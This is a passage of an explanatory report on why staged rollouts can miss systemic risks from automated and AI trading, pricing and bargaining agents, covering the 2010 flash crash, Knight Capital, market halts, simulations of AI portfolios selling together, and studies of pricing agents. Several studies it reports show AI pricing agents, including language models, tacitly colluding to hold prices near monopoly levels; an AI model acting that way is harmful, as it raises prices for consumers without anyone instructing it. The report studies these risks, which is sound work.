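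The method and the day's conditions both differed between the two sales, so comparing them can't separate the effect of one from the other. The comparison does show that a previous sale of the same size was poor evidence about the next one. The company had already tested the full quantity, which is more than most staged rollouts do before their last stage, but with different software and in a different market.

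Suppose the company had instead tried the volume-only program on a calm day with 1 per cent of the order, or 750 contracts. The intermediaries could have held all of them without rushing to resell any. Together they could hold up to 6,000 contracts, enough to absorb a trial of about 8 per cent of the order even with no other buyers. Volume would have stayed near its normal level, the program would have sold at a steady pace, and the trial would have shown no problem. Repeating it on more calm days would have provided evidence only about calm days.

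Someone could still have found the weakness without a crash by working out from the program's instructions how fast it would sell if volume tripled. The market's response to selling at that speed would have been much harder to predict.

### The dispute over the cause

The day after the findings came out, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to their emphasis on the sell program. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. It also said that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The joint report's figures support the last point, since 40,000 of the contracts were still unsold when the price reached its lowest.

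These shares of volume understate how much the program mattered. When two high-frequency traders pass a contract back and forth, volume rises but nobody has to find a lasting buyer. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that during the fall, accounts that were selling for the day sold 33,944 more contracts, net, than accounts that were buying for the day bought. The program sold about 35,000 then. By these figures, its sales were as large as the entire shortage of lasting buyers, though others would have traded differently without it. The studies aren't fully independent, because the joint report drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis.

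In April 2015 the authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. His program placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and kept moving them so that they would not trade. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that heavy selling is coming. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's spoofing had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. According to a civil order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the fake orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the unfilled sell orders in the order book.

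Sarao cancelled those orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed only by driving buyers away earlier. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that they did, because they reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They conclude that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause, and that the unsettled market and the sell program together are enough to explain the crash. They say they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to such distant orders.

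*CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, offers the simpler defence that Sarao had done the same thing thousands of times, so it can't have caused the crash that day. This is a poor argument, and it is the same one as inferring from a clean rollout that AI agents are safe. Conduct that does no visible harm on a thousand ordinary days may still contribute to a crash when buyers are scarce. If the argument were sound, it would also clear the high-frequency traders, who behaved as usual too.

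Aldrich and colleagues found another possible factor. Reports of trades in the fund that tracks the S&P 500 became increasingly delayed at about the time the crash started. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system began to label the trades as late. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the data, or the rush of trading may have caused the delay. The recovery also followed the five-second pause, so it is hard to tell how much the pause contributed.

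The joint report's explanation, a large and badly designed order in a weak market, still has the best support. It remains uncertain how much each of the other programs contributed to the crash, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take up others' orders to slower investors who trade on a share's underlying value. A test of any one program would therefore not measure that probability.

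### Knight Capital: harm from a mixture of versions

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a staged deployment. The mixture of old and new versions exposed an ordinary defect in the firm's own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for its router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The company installed the code on a few servers a day from 27 July. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not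 retest the function.

A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The mistake had no visible effect in July because the exchange's program had not yet opened. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which did not record that it had already filled a customer's order and kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

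The attempted rollback made things worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but flagged orders kept coming in and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old code had been safe only with the old orders, and Knight restored it without blocking the flagged ones, reducing p from seven-eighths to zero.

Knight's failure is weaker evidence against staged rollouts than it might seem, because Knight left out the checks. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody treated them as alerts. The router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A canary comparison of the eight servers would probably have identified the faulty one within minutes.

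### Price bands, halts and pre-trade controls

Knight had also broken the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. It paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

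Pre-trade controls can also block only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, found that its controls blocked $255 billion. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion and briefly pushed down several European markets before the trader cancelled the order.

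Other rules apply to the whole market. US regulators banned stub quotes in 2010 and introduced price bands for individual shares from 2013. For most large companies, the band during most of the day is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen to a cent within three minutes.

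The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, fell far below the value of their holdings. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the rules adopted after 2010 proved inadequate to protect investors. The pauses were part of the problem because arbitrageurs, who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, could not value or hedge a fund while trading in many of those shares was paused. A pause that is sensible for one share can therefore cause trouble when hundreds occur together. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

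Market-wide trading halts were introduced after the crash of 1987. In 2010 they required a fall of 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash did not reach. Under rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

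The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could lock them in. However, its members had an interest in the system they were judging, and there was no similar market without halts for comparison. Shares fell further after some of the halts (the S&P 500 ended 16 March down 12 per cent), but this doesn't show that the halts failed, because investors had real news to react to. For the same reason, March 2020 is weak evidence about how well the halts would work in a fall caused by trading programs reacting to one another.

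The price bands failed in a different way on 3 June 2024, when the system that calculates and publishes them malfunctioned for almost an hour. Berkshire Hathaway's main shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185. The system's operator said a new software release might be responsible and switched to a backup site that was still running the previous version. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the erroneous trades.

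## AI-managed portfolios: selling together under stress

Automated selling can also build up over days. An AI agent that manages a client's portfolio may have a rule to sell shares when losses or price swings become too large. When only one agent follows such a rule, it protects its client and barely affects anyone else. But if agents with similar rules manage a large part of the market, their sales lower prices and can trigger the same rules again.

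Nobody has observed AI agents selling together when markets are under stress, because they don't yet manage enough money. The main evidence is a simulation in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) by Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher. Kohli modelled a stock market in which agents manage between 1 and 15 per cent of all shares, and measured how much the agents deepen the market's falls. The results depend on Kohli's assumptions, especially about how prices respond to selling.

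### The simulated market

The market consists of 20 large US companies. Each client has an agent that relies on one of five AI providers, and 80.5 per cent of clients use the same provider, which matches the largest provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The agents are simple programs, not language models, but Kohli gave them opinions about shares that agree with one another about as much as real language models' opinions do.

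Each agent checks its client's risk every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, which limits the typical size of the portfolio's price swings, expressed as an annual percentage. With Kohli's settings, these agents start selling when the market's volatility rises above roughly 20 per cent. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's exposure to shares once the portfolio has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak. The agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large market moves.

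Kohli simulated prices without agents by taking these companies' real returns on 8,312 trading days from 1990 to 2022, cutting them into blocks averaging 20 days, and joining randomly chosen blocks together. Using blocks preserves the way turbulent days cluster. The agents' trades then push these simulated prices up or down, so the simulation records exactly how much of each move the agents caused. Kohli's main measure, which this report calls the tail loss, is the size of the agents' effect on the market over five days at the threshold of the worst 1 per cent of cases.

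### Loop gain

Kohli summarises the feedback with the loop gain κ, the fraction of a price move that automated reactions add back in the next round.

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by a fraction Δ. Let p be the share of the market that agents manage, and f the fraction of that wealth under a selling rule. For each unit of wealth, the rule sells an amount sΔ. The agents together therefore sell a fraction f × s × p × Δ of the market. If selling a fraction x of the market lowers prices by cx, the second fall is κΔ, where

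κ = c × f × s × p.

The second fall triggers a third of size κ²Δ, and so on. The total is

Δ(1 + κ + κ² + …) = Δ/(1 − κ),

as long as κ is below 1. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the last, and prices keep falling until something outside the formula stops them.

A simple example shows where s comes from. Suppose a client has $100 and wants to keep at least $80, and an agent's rule is to hold three times the difference in shares, which is $60. When share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth $54 and the client has $94 in total. Under the rule, the agent can now hold only 3 × $14 = $42 in shares, so it sells $12. This is 12 per cent of the client's original wealth, sold after a 10 per cent fall, so s is 1.2.

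An initial fall grows to 1.25 times its size when κ = 0.2, to twice its size when κ = 0.5, and to 20 times its size when κ = 0.95. Because κ is proportional to p, a wider release can raise κ through all of these values. The table uses invented numbers in which κ = 5p, so the threshold is at a share of 20 per cent.

| Share of the market, p | Loop gain, κ | A 2% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 2.1% |
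| 4% | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 19% | 0.95 | 40% |

Raising the share from 10 to 19 per cent makes the fall ten times as large. The polynomial method of Cortez and colleagues would miss most of this increase, because 1/(1 − κ) contains every power of p. A quadratic curve through the values at 0, 4 and 10 per cent predicts a fall of about 8 per cent at a share of 19 per cent, instead of 40 per cent. A developer who knew the formula could measure κ at a small share and scale it up, but the measurement would have to be extremely precise. If the estimate at 1 per cent were 0.053 instead of 0.05, the developer would forecast a κ just above 1 at 19 per cent and wrongly conclude that the market had passed the threshold.

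### Why a rollout in a calm market would pass

In Kohli's full simulation, the tail loss was 62 basis points when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 141 at 5 per cent and 216 at 15 per cent. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the last figure is a fall of about 2.2 per cent on top of the market's other movements.

The market's annual volatility rose only from 19.5 per cent without agents to 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market. Volatility can be estimated from a year of daily prices only to within about 1 percentage point, so a developer or regulator who watched it would see nothing unusual at any stage.

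A calm market also rarely triggers the selling rules. While volatility stays low and few clients have lost 15 per cent, an agent with these rules holds shares much as any other investor would. In the formula, s is close to zero, so κ is close to zero however large p becomes. Raising the exposure share from 1 to 15 per cent during a calm year would test the agents' ordinary trading at a larger scale, but not the feedback between their selling rules.

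Kohli replayed the actual returns from seven past periods of market stress with agents added. In the 2020 crash, the 20 shares fell by 39.7 per cent from peak to trough without agents. Agents managing 10 per cent of the market deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, to about 48 per cent.

The agents also caused large temporary falls in the slow declines of 2008 and 2022, but in these they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. In the 2008 replay, the trough was 148 basis points shallower with agents than without them. A rollout that had come through a long bear market could therefore look well tested and still be dangerous in a fast crash.

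### Portfolio insurance before October 1987

Something similar happened with real money in 1987 without any AI. Funds using a strategy called portfolio insurance relied on a computer model to set how much they held in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. They sold as prices fell and bought as they rose, like the rule with the $80 minimum. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the US president, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were using the strategy by October. The amount had more than quadrupled that year. The Task Force's figures for share ownership imply that these funds held only about 2 per cent of the US market.

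Volatility rose somewhat in 1987, but before October it was not especially high by historical standards. The strategy may even have made the market look healthier, because pension funds that adopted it typically bought more shares, believing they could sell quickly.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10 per cent. A typical insurance model called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after such a fall, so the funds should have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see the funds had more to sell, and sold first. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, the largest one-day fall in its history. The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each fund had assumed it would find buyers, but all the funds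 needed them at once.

Portfolio insurance was one of several causes. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, also points to demands that futures traders who had lost money put up cash, and to trade reports that arrived more than an hour late. But ten sellers, many of them providers of portfolio insurance, accounted for half of Monday's futures volume outside the market makers. Carlson also notes that the danger was foreseeable. On 12 October the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". These concerns were based on how the strategy's rules worked, since its record up to then gave little cause for alarm.

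Kohli's simulation leaves out traders who sell before the rules trigger sales, so a real crash of AI-managed portfolios could be worse than simulated. It also leaves out bargain hunters, who could make the crash milder.

### What an early stage can reveal

Kohli's results also offer some support for staged rollouts. The formula for κ assumes that price impact is linear, so selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. Researchers studying real trading have found that impact grows roughly with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far. Kohli's main simulation uses this square-root rule. Each further sale then lowers the price by less than the one before, and the feedback weakens as selling continues. Kohli found no threshold between shares of 1 and 15 per cent at which selling became explosive.

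The tail loss also grew roughly with the square root of the share (the fitted exponent was 0.47). This rule predicts a loss of about 221 basis points at a share of 15 per cent, starting from 62 at 1 per cent, which is close to the 216 that Kohli found. The 2020 replay follows the same pattern, with 610 extra basis points at a share of 5 per cent and 858 at 10 per cent. A stage at 1 per cent therefore produces more than a quarter of the tail loss of a stage fifteen times as large. By contrast, failures that need pairs of agents almost vanish at small shares.

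This effect is hard to see outside a simulation, though. A tail loss of 62 basis points is less than a quarter of the market's typical five-day move. It also occurs in the worst 1 per cent of periods, and a three-month stage contains only about 60 overlapping five-day periods.

Kohli proposes an index that combines the size of the agents' net daily trades, the market's volatility and an estimate of price impact. In 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, the index calculated from the first two and a half years explained 56 per cent of the variation in tail loss over the next two and a half. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent on its own. A regulator could use such an index, but the developer of a single agent probably couldn't, because calculating it requires the total trades of all the platforms.

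The absence of a threshold also depends on buyers staying in the market. In one test, Kohli let price impact rise by up to three times in turbulent periods to represent buyers withdrawing, as many did in the flash crash of 2010. One of three simulated markets then collapsed, with the agents' effect on prices growing without limit. With linear impact and selling rules for every agent, the tail loss rose from 308 basis points at a share of 5 per cent to 1,052 at 20 per cent, much faster than the square root of the share. Even in that case, Kohli estimated a loop gain of only 0.06, still far from the threshold. Early stages are informative if price impact follows the same rule in a crisis as in normal trading, which a rollout in calm markets can't establish.

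### Different models with the same selling rules

Many people's first worry about AI in finance is monoculture, the reliance of many agents on the same few models, data or rules, so that their actions are correlated. The correlation limits how much a large number of agents can average out their mistakes. If the average correlation between two agents' opinions is ρ, then N agents are only as diverse as

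N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Kohli estimates ρ at about 0.49, so millions of agents hold opinions as varied as those of two independent investors. Even if every agent used a different provider, the number would rise only to 3.5, because the providers' models also agree with one another.

A wider choice of models did not make crashes measurably milder in Kohli's test. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the tail loss by 0.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. An agent that rates one company above another sells the second to buy the first. Correlated ratings therefore crowd agents into particular shares but remove little money from the market as a whole. A risk rule makes an agent sell everything at once, and agents that rate companies differently still measure the same rise in volatility.

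The August 2007 losses of quantitative funds, which choose shares by computer model, look closer to crowding. Kohli cites research by Khandani and Lo, who found that funds with similar holdings reduced their borrowing at the same time. More varied models might have helped there.

To reduce market-wide selling, Kohli changed the rules instead:

- Giving agents different volatility limits, loss thresholds and ways of estimating risk cut the tail loss by 52 per cent.
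- Spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24 per cent.
- Combining both with a cap on the agents' total trading in busy periods cut it by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients.

In the combination, the cap took effect on only 0.7 per cent of days, though these may have been the days that mattered most. The best remedy also depends on the rule. Varying the settings worked well for volatility targets, because agents with different limits don't all sell on the same day. It did little for drawdown rules, which already take effect at different times because clients hold different mixes of shares and cash. Slower selling worked better for drawdown rules, because each sale is large.

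Older automated advisers had some of this protection by accident. Kohli simulated an adviser that reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates, and ignores volatility in between. With the same opinions, the AI agents produced about 1.5 to 1.9 times its tail loss, although the uncertainty is wide. A developer who replaces monthly reviews with constant monitoring may improve the service for each client while removing the delays that kept clients from selling together.

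Model diversity protects against the failure of one provider. When Kohli fed false bad news to the dominant provider's agents, the market fell by up to 105 basis points. When the news went to the agents of one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 19 basis points. But when it reached every provider, the market fell about as far with ten equal providers (128 basis points) as with one dominant provider (122).

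### Language models that trade on the same false information

An experiment with real language models supports the last result. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade in 64 invented situations. They compared the part of each decision that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in this part, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models would remove only about half of this unexplained variation. The seven models form just 21 overlapping pairs, so the trend with capability is less certain than it looks. Some of the agreement may also be sensible, since good models should react similarly to the same facts.

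Ross and colleagues then let language models trade a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. A developer watching this rollout would have seen the market improve at every stage.

The result reversed when every model received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Pricing errors then grew with the models' share and reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders alone. This was a severe test, because the models were constantly told to trade on the lower value and the simulated market had no informed human investors to trade against them. Still, the result shows that a larger share of the same agents can be beneficial under the conditions of the rollout and harmful under others.

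Ross and colleagues treat correlated models as a risk to the whole market, while Kohli finds that they matter mainly for individual shares. The number of assets in each simulation explains much of the difference. In a market with one asset, agents can't move from one share to another, so every shared opinion pushes the whole market. Both simulations suggest that a wider choice of providers does little to protect against an error that reaches all of them.

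### Warnings from the Bank of England and doubts among traders

Officials at the Bank of England have warned about correlated trading agents for several years. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that such agents could make markets more efficient in good times but more brittle under stress. Hall called this a future risk, not one already visible in markets.

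By 2026 the Bank of England was running its own tests. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee in April that the work would focus on herding that could worsen selloffs. In June, Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026) described simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents cause herding. The simulations may also help determine whether markets need a switch that would halt trading by faulty AI models everywhere at once. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

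Many traders expect this to continue. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they think the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will protect their jobs for a while. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, found the same caution in a survey, although nearly half of the firms already had generative AI in production. But *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, quotes a manager who is considering whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager. In cryptocurrency, the head of the data company Nansen told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028, though Nansen's business gives its head a reason to be optimistic.

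Kohli's feedback requires many portfolios that sell automatically on similar signals, not an AI that can replace a professional trader, so the traders may still be right about their own jobs. Investors already have up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility in some form. In a March 2026 survey that Kohli cites, 22 per cent of 938 US investors used AI to help with portfolio decisions. Most of them presumably still place their own orders, which gives them time to hesitate and to disagree. Nobody has measured how much of the market AI agents already manage without investors placing the orders, so a developer planning a rollout does not know the current value of p.

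## Pricing and bargaining agents: failures that need a particular counterparty

In pricing and bargaining, two agents can be enough to cause harm, depending on which two interact, whereas AI-managed portfolios deepen a crash because many of them sell at once. A pricing agent that competes normally against a human may keep prices high when its rival is another agent. A shopping agent that does well among honest sellers may do badly among sellers who know its weaknesses.

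### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Regulators introduced the rule because they worried about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The data help drivers find cheap fuel but also let pricing software track a station's rivals all day. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to the stations in 2017.

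Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to measure the software's effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and the wholesale price. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a short article with the same title. For each station, the team found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to rivals, and the sensitivity to crude oil prices and to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

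A station that buys new software may also have an ambitious manager who would have raised margins anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from headquarters. Such support makes adoption cheaper but shouldn't depend on any one station's manager. The method could still mislead if a brand changed its pricing in some other way at the same time.

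Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but stations with no local competitor gained little or nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted. The announcement of a talk by Ershov at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 per cent, so the size of the increase is less certain than its dependence on every station adopting.

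An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), under the same title, gives more detail on pairs of stations. It used three measures instead of four and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so its figures are not directly comparable. Average margins and prices did not change when only one station of a pair adopted, but margins rose by about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both did.

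### A trial at half the stations

If a vendor had first given the software to one station in every two-station town, half the stations in those towns would have had it, and the draft's results imply that margins would not have changed. If the vendor had instead assigned it at random to 10 per cent of stations, both stations would have had it in only one two-station town in 100. A trial at isolated stations would have looked even better, because the highest prices at those stations fell after adoption.

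In the draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. A vendor that watched each stage for a month would have finished the rollout before the increase began.

The vendor's metrics might not have helped either. Its customers are the stations, which benefit from higher margins, so the vendor has little reason to show on its dashboard what those margins cost drivers.

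### How software learns to punish a price cut

Simulations had already shown how independent programs could keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Two programs, each setting the price for one firm, chose among 15 prices in every period. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry Q(s, a) for charging price a after the two firms had charged the pair of prices s. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

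new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit. The programs started with random prices and gradually shifted to the price with the highest entry. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

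The programs settled on prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. On average, the programs earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made compared with competitive pricing.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices mostly returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The program that had cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit, on average. The high prices depended on the threat of this retaliation. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight (δ = 0.35), the programs' extra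 profit fell to 16 per cent of a monopolist's extra profit. It was also small when the programs could not remember past prices and so could not punish a cut.

It may take two pricing programs to keep prices high, as an invented example shows. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €700 at a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,300 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn €700 for five days before prices recover. If the rival is a manager who takes a week to react, the station gains 7 × €300 = €2,100 and then loses 5 × €300 = €1,500, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival is software that reacts within a day, the station gains only €300 and still loses €1,500. The high price therefore does not last when a program competes with a slow manager, because the program has a reason to undercut, but two programs have no reason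 to undercut each other.

German stations behaved much like this. In markets where both stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, while its response to price increases did not change. A fixed rule to match any lower price would produce similar behavior but take effect at once, so the year's delay suggests that the software had to learn.

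### Objections to the simulations

Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakens as firms are added. The programs' extra profit fell from 85 per cent of the monopolist's with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Part of the drop comes from slower learning, because the table each program learns from grows to more than 750,000 entries with four firms. When the researchers let the programs experiment more, the three-firm figure rose to about 75 per cent.

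Learning time is a more serious objection. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months at one price a minute and 97 years at one price an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for so long. Critics such as Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, and separately Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, have raised practical problems of this kind, including how easily a competitor can exploit such programs.

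The outcome also varies with the algorithm. According to the draft by Assad and colleagues, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that how far prices rise depends on how sophisticated a program's design is. Clark and Ershov note that some combinations of algorithms make competition fiercer. High prices can even be a mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which programs without memory, which had no way to punish anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory.

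These objections are good reasons to doubt that every pair of pricing programs will collude, but they are less reassuring about a staged rollout. If collusion depends on which algorithms interact, a trial that found no collusion with one competitor's software is weak evidence about what will happen with the next competitor's.

### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need the long training period because they can already reason about prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether these models also charge high prices, and an August 2026 revision added results for a newer model. Two agents, each working for a competing firm, set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were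 to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or indicate that the competitor was a program.

The main experiment used GPT-4 with two versions of the instructions, each run 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. With costs of 1 per unit, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The version that mentioned lower prices led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The version that stressed profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily choose either wording without expecting it to affect competition.

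In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79. Profits averaged 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, so after two years of progress in models, the agents still captured about 43 per cent of the possible gain.

The price an agent charged also depended on its opponent. When an agent told to protect profitability faced one told about lower prices, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the first agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and the second earned more by undercutting it. A developer who tests an agent against one opponent therefore can't assume it will charge the same price against another.

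Testing a pricing agent without a competitor would not reveal collusion. Fish and colleagues ran this test to choose a model, and GPT-4 quickly found the monopoly price, which is the right price for a firm with no competitors. Asking the model was no more useful, since ChatGPT replied that it would not lead a user into collusion.

The agents' written plans suggest a possible cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The effects are small, but they show that the plans influenced the agents' pricing.

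The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning simulations. Agents whose instructions stressed profitability moved their prices by only about a tenth of any change in their competitor's previous price, and agents with the other instructions by about a fiftieth. The agents may have been reluctant to start a price war but not much inclined to retaliate if a competitor cut its price. The difference in speed matters more for a rollout. These agents reached high prices within 300 decisions, so a stage of ordinary length could reveal the problem, provided it let two of them compete and someone compared their prices with a competitive benchmark.

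### Shopping and bargaining agents

Rival pricing agents share an interest in high prices, but a shopping agent and a seller have opposing interests in each deal. The danger for the shopping agent is therefore that the seller is stronger, faster or dishonest.

The best trial of bargaining agents with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and an agent to buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then negotiated for a week on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned.

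Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

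The people with weaker agents did not notice the loss. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A developer who used satisfaction surveys to check a rollout would have missed the loss. The loss could also grow without any change to the agent if the people on the other side switched to better models.

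All the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The evidence on faster and dishonest sellers comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation that Microsoft researchers built. Agents for up to 100 customers ordered Mexican food or hired contractors from up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price.

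The models favoured the first offer far too heavily, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

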